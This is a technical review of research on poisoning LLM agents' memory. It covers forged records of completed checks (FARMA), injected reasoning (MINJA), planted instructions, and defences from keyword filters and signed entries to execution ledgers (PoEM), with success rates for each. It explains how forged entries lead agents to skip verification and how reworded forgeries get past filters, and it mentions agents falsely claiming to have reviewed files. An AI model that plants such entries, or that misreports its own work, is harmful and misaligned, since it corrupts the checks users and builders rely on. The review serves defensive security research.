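| An instruction to answer without searching | Possibly nothing, since it is a command | A filter or model that notices a command in stored text |
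| A false record that the agent has already searched | The agent's own past | A log of earlier runs |

A false record may contain no false statements about Liverpool, and could even include the right manager's name. Its false claim is about what the agent did, so no web page can contradict it. It also contains no instruction that a filter could recognise.

Forged reasoning can also keep other errors from being corrected. An agent that reads only the old manager's name may still search and find the new one. If the name is stored with a false record of a completed search, the agent has less reason to look. FARMA's tests did not combine a false record with a false fact in this way, so the size of this effect is unknown.

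Karamchandani and colleagues say an agent can reasonably skip a repeated check when the record is authentic. An agent that skips the check because of a forged record is therefore doing what the store's designer intended. They argue that an agent that always rechecks would resist the attack but no longer save the work that makes a reasoning store worth having.

The forged traces were more specific for some tasks than for others. For the medical-records agent, they described the required checks on data from one named source as already complete. For the question-answering agent, they described only a history in which answering directly had been reliable for that class of question, without stating that the agent had already looked up the fact in question.

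### Why several entries can persuade more than one

In the tests, FARMA planted three forged traces and then added more over ten rounds to support them. More entries help the attacker partly because top-k retrieval returns only $k$ entries. If $k = 5$ and five forged entries match a question better than any genuine trace, the agent retrieves only forged ones.

Agreement also looks like evidence. Suppose an agent starts with a 20% belief that a fact has been checked, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that an entry reporting a check is three times as likely to exist if the check happened. If $n$ such entries are independent, the odds become

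$$\frac{1}{4} \times 3^n.$$

One entry raises the probability from 20% to 43%, and four raise it to 95%. But if one person wrote all four, the last three add almost no evidence, so the probability should stay near 43%. A language model doesn't carry out this calculation, but it faces the same difficulty because it can't reliably tell four separate records from one writer's four copies.

The evidence that the number of entries matters is mixed. Karamchandani and colleagues say that the first three entries alone sometimes worked but were unreliable against some defences, though they give no success rates. In one experiment on the medical-records task, Rahman and Kim scored notes one at a time, and most misled the agent. A single entry can therefore be enough when nothing else in the prompt counters it.

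A better test of competition between entries comes from an earlier attack called MINJA. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) fixed the number of attack queries and varied the number of ordinary queries, which added genuine entries to the store. With one set of medical records, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% with 25 ordinary queries to 31.1% with 100. With another set it fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and on a shopping task it hardly changed. Genuine entries can therefore crowd out malicious ones, but not reliably enough for a builder to depend on.

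### FARMA's results on three agents

Karamchandani and colleagues ran 50 trials for each result below, each pairing a clean run with a poisoned one.

| Agent without defences | Model | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 92.9–100% |
| Medical records | GPT-4o | 100% | 92.9–100% |
| Medical records | Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 92.9–100% |
| Question answering | GPT-4o-mini | 52% | 38.5–65.2% |
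| Shopping | GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 34.8–61.5% |

The rate on the medical-records task was 100%, which is possible only if the agent made its checks in all 50 clean runs and skipped them in all 50 poisoned runs.

The attack succeeded in 26 of 50 question-answering trials. The paper does not report how often the agent skips the lookup without forged traces, so the other 24 may be trials where the agent resisted the forged traces or would have skipped the lookup anyway.

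Chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Random variation between runs would produce a success rate of at most 25% on average, and the interval for the question-answering agent's success rate starts well above that.

The paper also does not report whether the attack made answers less accurate. The 52% measures how often behaviour changed, so the share of wrong answers could be much lower.

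Karamchandani and colleagues also measured how much agents rely on stored reasoning when not under attack. Over 100 ordinary tasks, the medical-records agent retrieved traces 98% of the time and used what it retrieved 63.3% of the time. They give no matching figures for the question-answering agent, which may simply have relied less on its store.

### Whether two visible passages protected the question-answering agent

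Karamchandani and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the information in the agent's prompt when it made its decision. The question-answering agent had two retrieved passages, and the shopping agent had three product listings. The medical-records agent had to choose between importing data directly and validating or rejecting it, with nothing in its prompt to weigh against the forged traces.

This is plausible, but the passages could also have made the attack look weaker by causing skipped lookups. An agent with two relevant passages may decide that it has enough evidence and answer without a further lookup, even in the clean run. That trial then can't count as a success for the attacker, which lowers the success rate. Without the clean skip rate, we can't separate the two explanations.

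The medical-records traces also named the exact source of the data, while the question-answering traces covered a whole class of questions. An agent could reasonably give more weight to a trace about the specific item it is handling. Only the medical-records agent faced a yes-or-no choice, which was whether to import a batch of records.

A direct test would keep the questions and forged traces the same and change only the passages. One group of runs would have no passages, one would have relevant passages, and one would have unrelated passages of the same length. If competing evidence protects the agent, only the relevant passages should lower the share of careful runs that the attack changes. A second test could keep the passages the same and make the forged traces specific to each question. Karamchandani and colleagues ran neither test, so their explanation for why three quite different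 tasks gave different results remains a guess.

### The same attack with a simpler choice

Rahman and Kim's version of the task comes closer to removing the retrieved passages, since they describe none for the agent to weigh against its memory. In each of their scenarios, the agent chooses whether to perform a required safety step or skip it. For question answering, that step is verifying the claim before answering.

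| | Karamchandani and colleagues | Rahman and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Look further or answer | Perform a stated verification step or skip it |
| Other evidence in the prompt | Two retrieved passages | None described |
| Models | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Question-answering trials | 50 | 60 per model |
| Success without defences | 52% | 100% |

The figures in the last column are for overt forgeries, which openly claim that the step is complete. Rahman and Kim reported 180 successes in 180 trials for each model, pooled over the three scenarios. All 60 of each model's question-answering trials must therefore have succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of 94.0% to 100%.

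This fits the idea that competing passages protected the agent in the first study, but it also fits the other explanations. Rahman and Kim gave their agent verification as an explicit option, and the agent must have chosen it in every clean run for the attack to succeed every time. The first study's agent may have skipped many lookups even without an attack. In real use, an agent is rarely offered verification as one of two choices and has to think of looking something up on its own.

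The 100% figure therefore describes how these models behave at a simple decision point when their input includes a note that the work is done. The 52% figure comes from a task more like real searching, but the highest possible rate on that task is unknown. Neither is a good estimate of how often a deployed agent would skip a lookup.

Rahman and Kim also tested the agents with genuine notes about steps that had taken place, a comparison missing from FARMA's tests. Undefended agents given these notes skipped the step in 99% to 100% of trials on average. On question answering, Llama-3.1-8B skipped it in 58 of 60 trials. The models thus responded almost identically to genuine and overtly forged notes. Any note of this kind seems to be enough to make them skip the step, so a genuine note that is out of date should have much the same effect.

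### Whether stronger models are easier to mislead

Rahman and Kim also tested reworded forgeries, which only imply that the step has been handled. These worked much better on the two GPT models than on the small Llama model.

| Model | Overt forgeries | Reworded forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 180 of 180 | 295 of 300 (98%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 180 of 180 | 294 of 300 (98%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 180 of 180 | 133 of 300 (44%) |

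They call this a capability paradox. They think a stronger model is more likely to act on what a note implies because it is better at working that out, so they expect the threat to grow as models improve.

The explanation makes sense for Llama-3.1-8B. Every overt forgery worked on it, so it was not generally harder to fool than the others, and it may have failed to pick up the hint in the reworded notes. But the data don't support a trend. All three models date from 2024, two come from the same developer, and the only large difference is between those two and the much smaller Llama model. GPT-4o is more capable than GPT-4o-mini, yet their results are the same.

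The 300 trials also contain less information than 300 independent trials would, because they are 20 repeats of each of 15 combinations (five wordings in three scenarios). If a given note tends to work either nearly always or hardly ever on a given model, the effective sample size is closer to 15 than to 300. Rahman and Kim don't split the reworded results by scenario, so the rate for question answering alone is unknown.

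In another experiment, on the medical-records task only, a language model wrote new notes aimed at each victim model. Without any defence, 100% of the notes worked on GPT-4o-mini, 77% on GPT-4o and 62% on Llama-3.1-8B, so here GPT-4o resisted more of the notes than the weaker GPT-4o-mini. But the search stopped after ten successful notes, and the percentages are consistent with totals of only 10, 13 and 16 notes, so they are very weak evidence of a difference between the models.

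Other attacks show no clear pattern either. Dong and colleagues found an average success rate of 68.9% on question answering with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but on shopping the rate rose from 77.4% with GPT-4 to 98.9% with GPT-4o. FARMA succeeded every time on all three models in the medical-records task, so no difference between them could appear.

A more cautious conclusion is that greater capability did not protect these models. The results for the Claude models in *The Memory Trap* also suggest this, since those models were much newer and still skipped needed checks after reading notes about confirmation. Whether stronger models are worse is an open question, and answering it would require testing many models of different sizes from the same family on the same notes.

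### Planted instructions in models from 2026

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, but with planted instructions instead of forged reasoning. The benchmark runs an agent through a series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. One tool result early in the series contains an attacker's instruction, such as an order to send a payment. The memory system may store this instruction, and the researchers count how often the agent carries it out in later tasks.

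With GPT-5.6-Luna, the agent carried out a simple version of the instruction in 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on which of five memory systems it used. Tuning the instruction to each memory system raised this range to between 9% and 46%. With four of the five systems, the agent acted on the simple version in only about a quarter of the tasks where it was retrieved into the prompt.

The tuned instructions also worked on three other models, though the ranking of the models changed with the memory system. With the Letta memory system, GPT-5.6-Luna carried out the instruction in 46% of later tasks and the older GPT-5.4-mini in 5%. With Memora, GPT-5.6-Luna did so in 30% and GPT-5.4-mini in 49%. This is not a clean comparison of models, because the researchers had tuned the instructions on GPT-5.6-Luna, but it suggests that the design of the memory can matter as much as the model.

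An instruction could also spread through the store without further help from the attacker. An agent that obeyed it might write a new entry about what it had done, and later tasks could retrieve both entries. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that several such entries may look like an established precedent, which is the effect FARMA is designed to create. They did not test this separately.

Finally, they filled the memory with about 48 earlier conversations before the attack. The agent then carried out the instruction in at most 5.3% of later tasks. With Memora, 45% of the runs still contained at least one success, because each run had many tasks. FARMA's clean runs began with an empty memory, and Karamchandani and colleagues don't describe adding genuine traces to the poisoned runs. The success rates they report may therefore be higher than an attacker would achieve against a store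 used for months.

### What other attacks falsify

FARMA is one of several attacks on the text that agents retrieve. AgentPoison (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) plants false examples that the agent retrieves only when a question contains a particular trigger phrase. In MINJA, the attacker is an ordinary user whose questions lead the agent itself to store bad reasoning. MemoryGraft (Srivastava and He) plants false records of successful tasks. PoisonedRAG, as Karamchandani and colleagues describe it, adds false passages to a collection of documents.

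| Attack | What the attacker falsifies | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Passages about the world | Can add documents to the collection |
| AgentPoison | Examples or passages tied to a trigger | Can add entries, has a suitable embedding model, and the user's question contains the trigger |
| MINJA | Reasoning that the agent writes and stores | Can ask questions of an agent whose users share one memory |
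| MemoryGraft | Records of successful tasks | Can supply material that the agent takes in |
| FARMA | Records of checks already made | Can write to memory |

Chen, Xiang and colleagues tested AgentPoison on a ReAct agent answering StrategyQA questions. The agent retrieved passages from a collection of 10,000 taken from Wikipedia, not its own earlier reasoning, so the test is not a close match for the problem of skipped lookups. The researchers added four poisoned entries and asked 229 questions. They counted the attack as successful if the agent finished with a wrong or unhelpful answer.

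| Model and retriever | Accuracy with no attack | Accuracy after poisoning, without the trigger | All retrieved entries poisoned, with the trigger | Wrong or unhelpful answer, with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, DPR | 66.7% | 65.7% | 65.5% | 58.6% |
| GPT-3.5, REALM | 59.6% | 57.6% | 64.7% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3 70B, DPR | 47.5% | 47.5% | 58.4% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3 70B, REALM | 51.0% | 47.0% | 66.7% | 72.5% |

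Questions without the trigger were mostly unaffected, so a builder who tested only ordinary questions would probably miss the attack. The last column may overstate the attack's effect, because the agents often answered wrongly without it. Llama 3 70B with DPR, for example, was already wrong on 52.5% of questions. If the column includes such errors, as the measure's definition suggests, the attack added about 20 to 30 percentage points of wrong answers. The paper reports an average end-to-end success rate of 63% across this agent and two others. The figure of more than 80% in its abstract is close to the average rate for retrieval alone.

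MINJA comes closer to attacking stored reasoning. Dong and colleagues built an agent that answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. It saved each question with its chain of thought and final answer, then retrieved the five most similar records as examples. For each of nine chosen terms, the attacker asked ten questions, mixed with 30 from ordinary users. The agent reproduced the attacker's faulty reasoning in 68.9% of test questions containing the term. Rates for individual terms ranged from 40% to 100% with GPT-4 and from 30% to 100% with GPT-4o.

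This agent stored every run, because nobody judged whether its answers were right. Keeping only answers known to be correct would have blocked many of the bad records. The attack also lowered accuracy on questions without the chosen terms by 10 percentage points.

FARMA's entries are designed to make an agent skip a check it would otherwise have made. This contribution is narrower than Karamchandani and colleagues suggest when they describe an agent's reasoning history as an unexplored target. MINJA had already corrupted stored chains of thought, and MemoryGraft's entries pair questions with the traces that answered them. But MINJA was designed to produce a wrong answer, and its agent had no search tool, so it had no lookup to skip.

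### How a forged record gets into memory

FARMA assumes that the attacker can already write to memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who can't. In its benchmark, MPBench, the attacker controls only outside material, such as a web page, an email or a file, and the agent decides what to store after reading it.

Of their six types of attack, the one most like a forged trace is a false precedent, a made-up record of a past task that went well. They compared two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using GPT-OSS-120B. The bottom row is the product of the two rows above it.

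| | OpenClaw, false precedent | OpenClaw, direct instruction | Hermes, false precedent | Hermes, direct instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entered memory | 31.7% | 18.3% | 73.3% | 42.7% |
| Affected a later session, once stored | 11.7% | 44.2% | 35.5% | 86.3% |
| Both | 3.7% | 8.1% | 26.0% | 36.8% |

False precedents got into memory more often than direct instructions but had less influence once there. Dash and colleagues use "attack success rate" for the first row alone, so their 73.3% for Hermes isn't comparable to FARMA's 52%. The combined rate of 26.0% is a fairer comparison, although the tasks were different, such as file handling and email, and the false precedents gave the agent a procedure to repeat instead of a claim that a check was complete.

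The difference between the agents comes largely from how they handle memory. Hermes stores material more freely and loads its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of each session. OpenClaw stores less and reads its memory only when it calls a memory search tool. Storing and loading memory more freely helps an agent learn from experience, but it also lets in more of what an attacker writes.

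Attackers can also tamper with the memory of commercial products. Karamchandani and colleagues cite SpAIware, a demonstration that hidden instructions in outside content could add entries to ChatGPT's long-term memory, and report that OpenAI took more than two months to fix the flaw. They also cite Salt Labs, which found flaws in ChatGPT plugins that let outsiders write to a user's context. Dash and colleagues mention further incidents involving Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock.

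OWASP, which publishes security guidance for software developers, includes "Memory and Context Poisoning" (ASI06) in its 2026 list of the ten main risks for agents. According to Karamchandani and colleagues, the risk is greatest where several agents share a store, because they read each other's entries. These cases make FARMA's assumption about write access believable, but neither paper describes any of them as using a false record of a completed check.

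## Defences that judge a stored entry by its content or author

If an attacker can write to an agent's memory, a builder can try to check each entry before the agent relies on it. Most of the checks researchers have tested assess whether the entry contains suspect words, differs from the rest of the store, was signed by an authorised writer, or has the marks of a forgery.

### Suspect words

A keyword filter rejects entries that contain words or phrases from a fixed list. It takes almost no compute and stops an attacker who plants a plain command to skip a check. But a forged trace contains no command, and when Karamchandani and colleagues gave their three agents a keyword filter, FARMA's success rate did not change on any of them.

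In *SMSR*, Sharma (2026) tried a broader filter that also looked for unusual text and for entries whose meaning didn't fit the store. The attacks planted false company policies in the memory of an agent that answers employees' questions. Across seven versions of the attack, each covering 15 scenarios, the filter never blocked more than one extra scenario.

### Entries that differ from the rest

An entry can look harmless until the agent applies it to a particular question. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares what different entries would lead the agent to do. For each retrieved entry, a model writes out how it would answer the question using that entry alone. A judge model then identifies the reasoning that most entries support, and the program drops any entry whose reasoning conflicts with it. The program also stores the rejected reasoning as a lesson, which the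 agent consults if it later plans something similar.

The method assumes that most of the memory is genuine, and under that assumption it helped against earlier attacks. On the MINJA question-answering task, it cut the attack success rate with GPT-4o-mini from 66.7% to 25.6%. Against AgentPoison on StrategyQA, it cut the end-to-end attack success rate by 5 to 19 percentage points across four setups, including a drop from 36% to 23% in one of them. The paper's headline claim of a reduction of over 95% fits the retrieval of poisoned medical records much better than the question-answering agent's final answers.

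A-MemGuard also needs several entries to compare. On the medical-records agent with a Llama model, the attack's end-to-end success rate was 42% when the program retrieved two entries and 4% when it retrieved eight. With a single entry, there is no majority. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on how agents form memories, uses an adapted version of A-MemGuard that skips validation in this case. The comparisons also increase token use, which rose from about 3,600 to 7,800 on medical records.

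FARMA's forged traces agree with each other, so they can become the majority. If three of four retrieved entries are forged, the genuine one is the outlier, and the program may drop it instead. On the question-answering agent, FARMA's success rate was 46% with A-MemGuard and 52% without a defence, a difference of 3 trials in 50. If A-MemGuard had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time.

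This may not have been a fair test of A-MemGuard. The poisoned memory may have held no genuine traces, in which case the defence had no genuine majority to rely on. On question answering, Karamchandani and colleagues also tested only a version that uses fixed rules instead of a judge model. They did test a judge model on medical records, and FARMA still succeeded every time.

Rahman and Kim built a simpler detector that measures how familiar an entry's words are from the agent's ordinary notes. It reduced the success of overt forgeries from 100% to 78%. Genuine notes scored between 0.111 and 0.286 for familiarity, while forgeries that avoided overt wording scored between 0.100 and 0.294, so no threshold could separate the two. The detector only compared words, and a more sophisticated one might do better.

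### Looking for the culprit after a failure

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, look for harmful entries after the agent has already done something wrong. Their program removes one retrieved entry $m_i$ from the memory $M$, runs the agent again on the same question $q$, and measures the change:

$$I(m_i) = h(q, y) - h(q, y_{-i}).$$

Here $y$ is the original output, $y_{-i}$ is the output without the entry, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. An entry scores 1 if removing it prevents the harm. But if two forged entries can each cause the same failure on their own, removing either one changes nothing, and both score 0. The program therefore also scores entries on whether they contradict others on the same subject, combines the two scores, and deletes the highest-ranked entries.

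On a MINJA question-answering task with GPT-4o, the audit reduced the attack's success rate from 70% to 0% when 20% of the entries were malicious. Replay alone left it at 32%, and looking for contradictions alone left it at 46%. The success rate after the audit was 60% when 25% of the entries were malicious, and 90% when 50% were. Neither score reliably identifies malicious entries once they support each other.

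The audit starts only when someone notices a failure, so a skipped lookup followed by a correct answer won't trigger it unless the builder counts the skipped lookup itself as the harm. Under that definition, replay could also find genuine traces that cause skipped lookups, since the calculation doesn't depend on who wrote them.

### Signed entries

Sharma's own defence, SMSR, starts by signing entries. When the agent's server stores an entry through the approved route, it computes a tag

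$$\tau_i = \text{HMAC}_K(\text{content}_i \parallel \text{session}_i \parallel \text{time}_i).$$

HMAC is a standard method for computing a short code, or tag, from a text and a secret key $K$, and $\parallel$ means joining the pieces together. Changing the text changes the tag, and nobody without the key can compute the right one. At retrieval, the program ignores every entry without a valid tag.

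Unsigned entries succeeded in 93% to 100% of scenarios without a defence and in none with signing. Fifteen scenarios per version is a small sample, but the complete block follows from how the tags work and would hold in a larger test as long as the key stays secret. When the attacker was a legitimate user whose entries the server signed, the attack still succeeded in 93% to 100% of scenarios.

Signing would stop a FARMA attacker who can edit the database but doesn't have the key. It wouldn't stop a compromised plugin that stores entries through the approved route, because those entries would get valid tags. Rahman and Kim assumed the second situation and, as one would expect, found that signing gave no protection on any of their three models.

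SMSR has another part for attackers who can get their entries signed. The program retrieves the 20 best-matching signed entries, draws five random sets of five, and answers the question once with each set. A judge model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the program returns an answer with the commonest label. If one of the 20 entries is malicious, each set has a 25% chance of including it. The chance that at least three sets include it is

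$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}(0.25)^i(0.75)^{5-i} \approx 10.4\%.$$

This is an upper limit on the attacker's success, and the measured rate over 450 trials was 8.0%. With three malicious entries among the 20, the limit rises to 68.4%. FARMA plants 13 entries, and if all 13 were among the 20, the limit would be practically 100%. The method also needs a judge that can recognise malicious answers, and a builder with a reliable judge could reject those answers without a vote. Each question takes ten model calls instead of one, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90% to 85%.

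In the same test, a defence in the style of A-MemGuard did slightly better, with an attack success rate of 3.8%. It compared the agent's answer with the model's answer without memory, and used the latter if they disagreed. The company in the scenarios is fictional, so the model couldn't have learned its policies in training. The defence would therefore be good at rejecting false policies, but it might also reject true ones. Sharma reports no accuracy figure for this defence on ordinary questions.

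### SENTINEL's score for forged reasoning

Karamchandani and colleagues designed SENTINEL specifically to stop FARMA. It checks entries in five layers, starting with the simplest.

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Keyword filter | Rejects entries containing words on a fixed list |
| Source label | Gives the entry a suspicion value of 0 if its stated source is the agent, 0.4 for a tool or other outside source, and 1 for an unknown source |
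| Suspicion threshold | Rejects entries whose value is too high |
| Pattern screen | Checks a second list of patterns and a risk score based on the suspicion value |
| Reasoning Guard | Scores entries that look like reasoning for five marks of forgery |

FARMA's entries name the agent as their source, so they receive a suspicion value of 0. Stopping them therefore depends on the Reasoning Guard, which examines whether an entry's content fits its stated source, whether its claims about earlier work are plausible, and whether its wording and layout resemble known forgeries. It gives each mark a score $s_i$ and calculates

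$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i s_i, \qquad w_i = 0.2.$$

The program rejects the entry if $F$ is above 0.5. No single mark is enough for rejection, which helps protect genuine traces with one suspicious feature.

| Defence (GPT-4o-mini) | Question answering | Medical records | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 100% | 48% |
| Keyword filter | 52% | 100% | 48% |
| A-MemGuard, fixed rules | 46% | 100% | 38% |
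| SENTINEL | 6% | 0% | 0% |

On question answering, SENTINEL cut FARMA's successes from 26 to 3 in 50 trials, a drop far too large to be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining success rate is 2.1% to 16.2%.

Karamchandani and colleagues then removed one layer at a time on the medical-records agent. FARMA's success rate stayed at 0% when they removed any one of the first four layers, but returned to 100% when they removed the Reasoning Guard. With the Reasoning Guard alone, it was 0%. The other layers were therefore unnecessary against this attack, though they may still be useful against cruder ones, such as a plain command or an entry from an unknown source.

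The Reasoning Guard's list of suspicious phrases came from an analysis of FARMA's templates. The test therefore shows how well SENTINEL catches forgeries it was built to recognise, which is easier than catching new ones. Karamchandani and colleagues, and Rahman and Kim, both report, in substance, that entries reworded with knowledge of the filter got past it about as often as entries got through with no defence.

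### How many genuine traces SENTINEL rejects

Karamchandani and colleagues ran SENTINEL on 326 genuine traces, and it rejected none. If those traces are typical of what a working agent would store, the true rejection rate is probably below 1.2%. Rahman and Kim reproduced the Reasoning Guard themselves and found that their reproduction blocked about a third of legitimate reuse. In a version of the test built with LangChain, a widely used agent framework, it blocked half.

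The gap most likely comes from the kind of trace each study included. Of the 326 traces, 26 were written by hand and 300 came from agents that started with an empty memory. Such agents have little earlier work to refer to, so their traces are less likely to resemble a log of completed checks. Rahman and Kim tested three styles of genuine note, including a formal audit log. SENTINEL rejected the audit logs because they used much the same language as a forgery, although the steps they recorded had really taken place.

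The one-third figure therefore reflects the mix of notes in the test. An agent that rarely writes audit logs would lose much less of its reuse, and one that writes only audit logs could lose nearly all of it. A builder can estimate the loss by running the filter on a sample of the agent's own traces, including some recorded after it has been in use for a while.

When forgeries are rare, a filter that rejects only a small share of genuine entries can still discard more genuine entries than forged ones. Suppose a store receives 10,000 entries, 100 of them forged, and a filter catches 90 of the forgeries. If it also rejects 1% of the genuine entries, it discards 99 of them, so slightly more than half of its rejections are mistakes. If it rejects a third of the genuine entries, it discards 3,300. A question-answering agent can recover from such a mistake by searching again, so the usual result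 is repeated work rather than a wrong answer.

Other kinds of filter can do more damage. Wei and colleagues tested a classifier trained to separate safe text from harmful text. In one GPT-4o-mini setup, the classifier cut accuracy on ordinary medical-records tasks from 83.0% to 19.1% and left the attack's end-to-end success rate at 100%.

### Why an entry can't prove that a check took place

Rahman and Kim argue that this trade-off affects every defence that examines only the entry. Their argument has four premises:

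1. The filter sees the entry's text, labels and signature, but has no separate record of what the agent did.
2. A valid signature proves who wrote the claim, or at least that it came through an approved route. It doesn't prove that the claim is true.
3. A true record and a false record of the same check can read alike and come from the same writer.
4. A filter that receives two identical entries has no basis for treating them differently.

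An entry saying that the agent looked up Liverpool's manager on Tuesday has the same text whether or not the search ran. A filter that judges only the text must therefore either accept both a true entry and an identical false one, or reject both and lose a genuine record. Distinguishing them requires evidence from outside the entry, such as a log of Tuesday's searches.

A false entry can have a valid signature even without an attacker. Smyth and colleagues found that agents often claimed to have reviewed every file when they hadn't. If such an agent saved its report, the server would correctly sign it as the agent's own work.

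The third premise is the most open to challenge, since forgeries might usually read differently in practice. Wei and colleagues found that benign and malicious records from 17 types of agent task shared less than 1% of the relationships they described. But those records described different events, so their contents would naturally differ. A forged trace describes the same kind of check as a genuine one, which is closer to the situation in Rahman and Kim's test, where familiarity scores overlapped.

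Sharma presents a stronger claim as a theorem: for any fixed filter that judges only content, an attacker can write a harmful entry that passes. This is false as stated, because a filter that rejects everything admits none. The proof shows only that a harmful entry can be as relevant to the question as any threshold requires. The argument from identical records avoids this problem because it allows for a filter that rejects the false record, as long as the filter also rejects the true one.

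### What these filters are still good for

The filters are still useful. SENTINEL takes less than a millisecond for each entry, checking a signature takes less than a microsecond, and neither needs another model call. Rahman and Kim's reproduction of SENTINEL stopped the overt forgeries in all 180 trials on each of their three models. Signing keeps out anyone who can't write through the approved route, so the builder has fewer ways in to guard.

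Signatures also help after an attack. Sharma's tags cover the session and time of each entry, so once a builder knows that a plugin was compromised, they can find and delete the entries it stored. Traces that the agent later wrote under the influence of those entries would have the agent's own valid tags, so finding them would require a separate search.

Deshmukh and Das's *MemShield* looks for coordinated attacks in the metadata of a group of entries, meaning details other than their text. This could help against an attack like FARMA, but would be less likely to help against a single forged trace.

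*ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) takes a newer approach that uses evidence from outside the entry. It links each stored lesson to the actions and observations that produced it, then trains a model to predict whether using the lesson would be risky. To get training examples, it runs the same task twice from the same starting point, once with the original lesson and once with the lesson's instructions neutralised. It labels the lesson risky if only the run with the original leads to a successful attack or a failed task. In use, the program rewrites risky lessons and scores them again before the agent sees them. Such links could help expose a forged trace, since it would have no matching search on record, but only if the attacker can't forge the search record as well.

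## Rules for when stored reasoning may replace a lookup

The simplest rule is that the agent ignores every stored claim that a fact was checked and looks the fact up again. This gives up the savings that Karamchandani and colleagues see as the point of a reasoning store, but a question-answering agent usually checks a fact with a web search, and preventing mistakes may be worth the extra searches.

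### The cost of always looking up again

Rahman and Kim tested this rule alongside their own defence. The rule stopped every attack but scored zero for usefulness, because their score counts only how often an agent can still skip a step that it really carried out earlier. An agent gets no credit for repeating the step and then answering correctly, or for using a trace as an example.

A fairer test compares the cost of a lookup with the loss it prevents. Let $p$ be the chance that the stored answer is wrong and $L$ the loss from giving a wrong answer. A new lookup costs $c$, counting both money and waiting time, and corrects a wrong answer with probability $r$. An agent that reuses the stored answer loses $pL$ on average. An agent that looks the fact up again pays $c$ and still loses $p(1-r)L$ on average. Looking it up is therefore cheaper when

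$$c < p\,r\,L.$$

According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, an undated price page, a web search costs 10 dollars per 1,000 calls, or one cent each, plus the model's usual rate for reading the retrieved text. For two smaller models, OpenAI bills that text as a fixed 8,000 tokens per search. At an invented rate of 1 dollar per million tokens, the text adds 0.8 cents. If the user's waiting time is worth another 0.2 cents, also an invented figure, then $c$ is 2 cents. With $r = 0.9$, the rule gives these thresholds:

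| Chance that the stored answer is wrong | Search again if a wrong answer costs more than |
|---|---|
| 10% | 22 cents |
| 1% | 2.22 dollars |
| 0.1% | 22.22 dollars |

A lookup's delay may matter more than its price. Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, timed requests for 149 live web pages. The median was 915 milliseconds, but one in twenty took more than 2,771 milliseconds. They assume another 500 milliseconds for the search, and Rahman and Kim measured about 1,218 milliseconds for one call to GPT-4o-mini. A lookup with one search, one page and one extra model call would take about 2.6 seconds, and three dependent lookups run in sequence would take nearly 8 seconds.

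A new lookup can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, for example if the search returns an unreliable page. If this happens to a right answer with probability $h$, the condition becomes

$$c < L\,\big[p\,r - (1-p)\,h\big].$$

With $p = 0.01$, $r = 0.9$ and $h = 0.01$, the bracket is $0.0090 - 0.0099 = -0.0009$, so even a search that took no time or compute would make answers slightly worse on average. The agent should therefore compare old and new evidence when they disagree, instead of automatically accepting the newer result.

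A builder can estimate $p$ by rechecking a sample of genuine traces. But attackers choose which questions to target, so $p$ may be close to 1 on those questions even if it is tiny on average. The estimate applies only to traces of lookups that happened, and the program needs a way to confirm that they did.

### How Proof-of-Execution Memory works

Rahman and Kim's defence, Proof-of-Execution Memory (PoEM), checks stored claims against an execution ledger that only the agent's trusted code can write to.

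Whenever this code carries out a required check, it adds an event to the ledger. Event $i$ contains the action $a_i$, its subject $x_i$ and a step number $s_i$. The code then computes a tag,

$$m_i = \text{HMAC}_k(a_i \parallel x_i \parallel s_i \parallel m_{i-1}),$$

where $k$ is a secret key and $m_{i-1}$ is the tag of the previous event. The first event uses a fixed starting value instead. SMSR computes its tags with the same function, but it signs what someone wrote in memory, whereas PoEM signs a record of what the code ran.

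When the agent later proposes to skip action $S$ for subject $x$, the code does the following:

1. It recomputes every tag in the ledger.
2. If any tag is wrong, it refuses the skip and carries out $S$.
3. If all the tags are right, it looks for an event with action $S$ and subject $x$.
4. If it finds one, it allows the skip. Otherwise, it carries out $S$.

Each tag depends on the one before it, so anyone who changes or inserts an event without the key breaks the chain. Deleting the newest events would leave a shorter chain that still passes, but this would only make the agent repeat some checks. Unlike SENTINEL, PoEM never reads the stored trace, so rewording a forgery has no effect.

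### A genuine lookup and a forged claim

Suppose the twelfth event in the ledger is a lookup of Liverpool's current manager. Its tag is

$$m_{12} = \text{HMAC}_k(\text{look up} \parallel \text{Liverpool's manager} \parallel 12 \parallel m_{11}).$$

When someone asks for the manager again, the agent retrieves its old trace and proposes to answer without searching. The code finds the twelfth event and allows the agent to skip the search.

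An attacker then plants a trace in which the agent has already confirmed who manages Everton. The agent proposes to skip that lookup too, but the ledger has no event for Everton's manager, so the code runs the search.

If the attacker plants a trace that gives the wrong name for Liverpool's manager, the code searches the ledger for a lookup of Liverpool's manager, finds the genuine twelfth event and lets the agent answer with the false name. The code misses the error because the event records that a search ran but not what it returned. Rahman and Kim argue that no harm results if the required step really took place. That argument doesn't hold for question answering, where the agent also needs the result of the lookup.

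### PoEM's results and their limits

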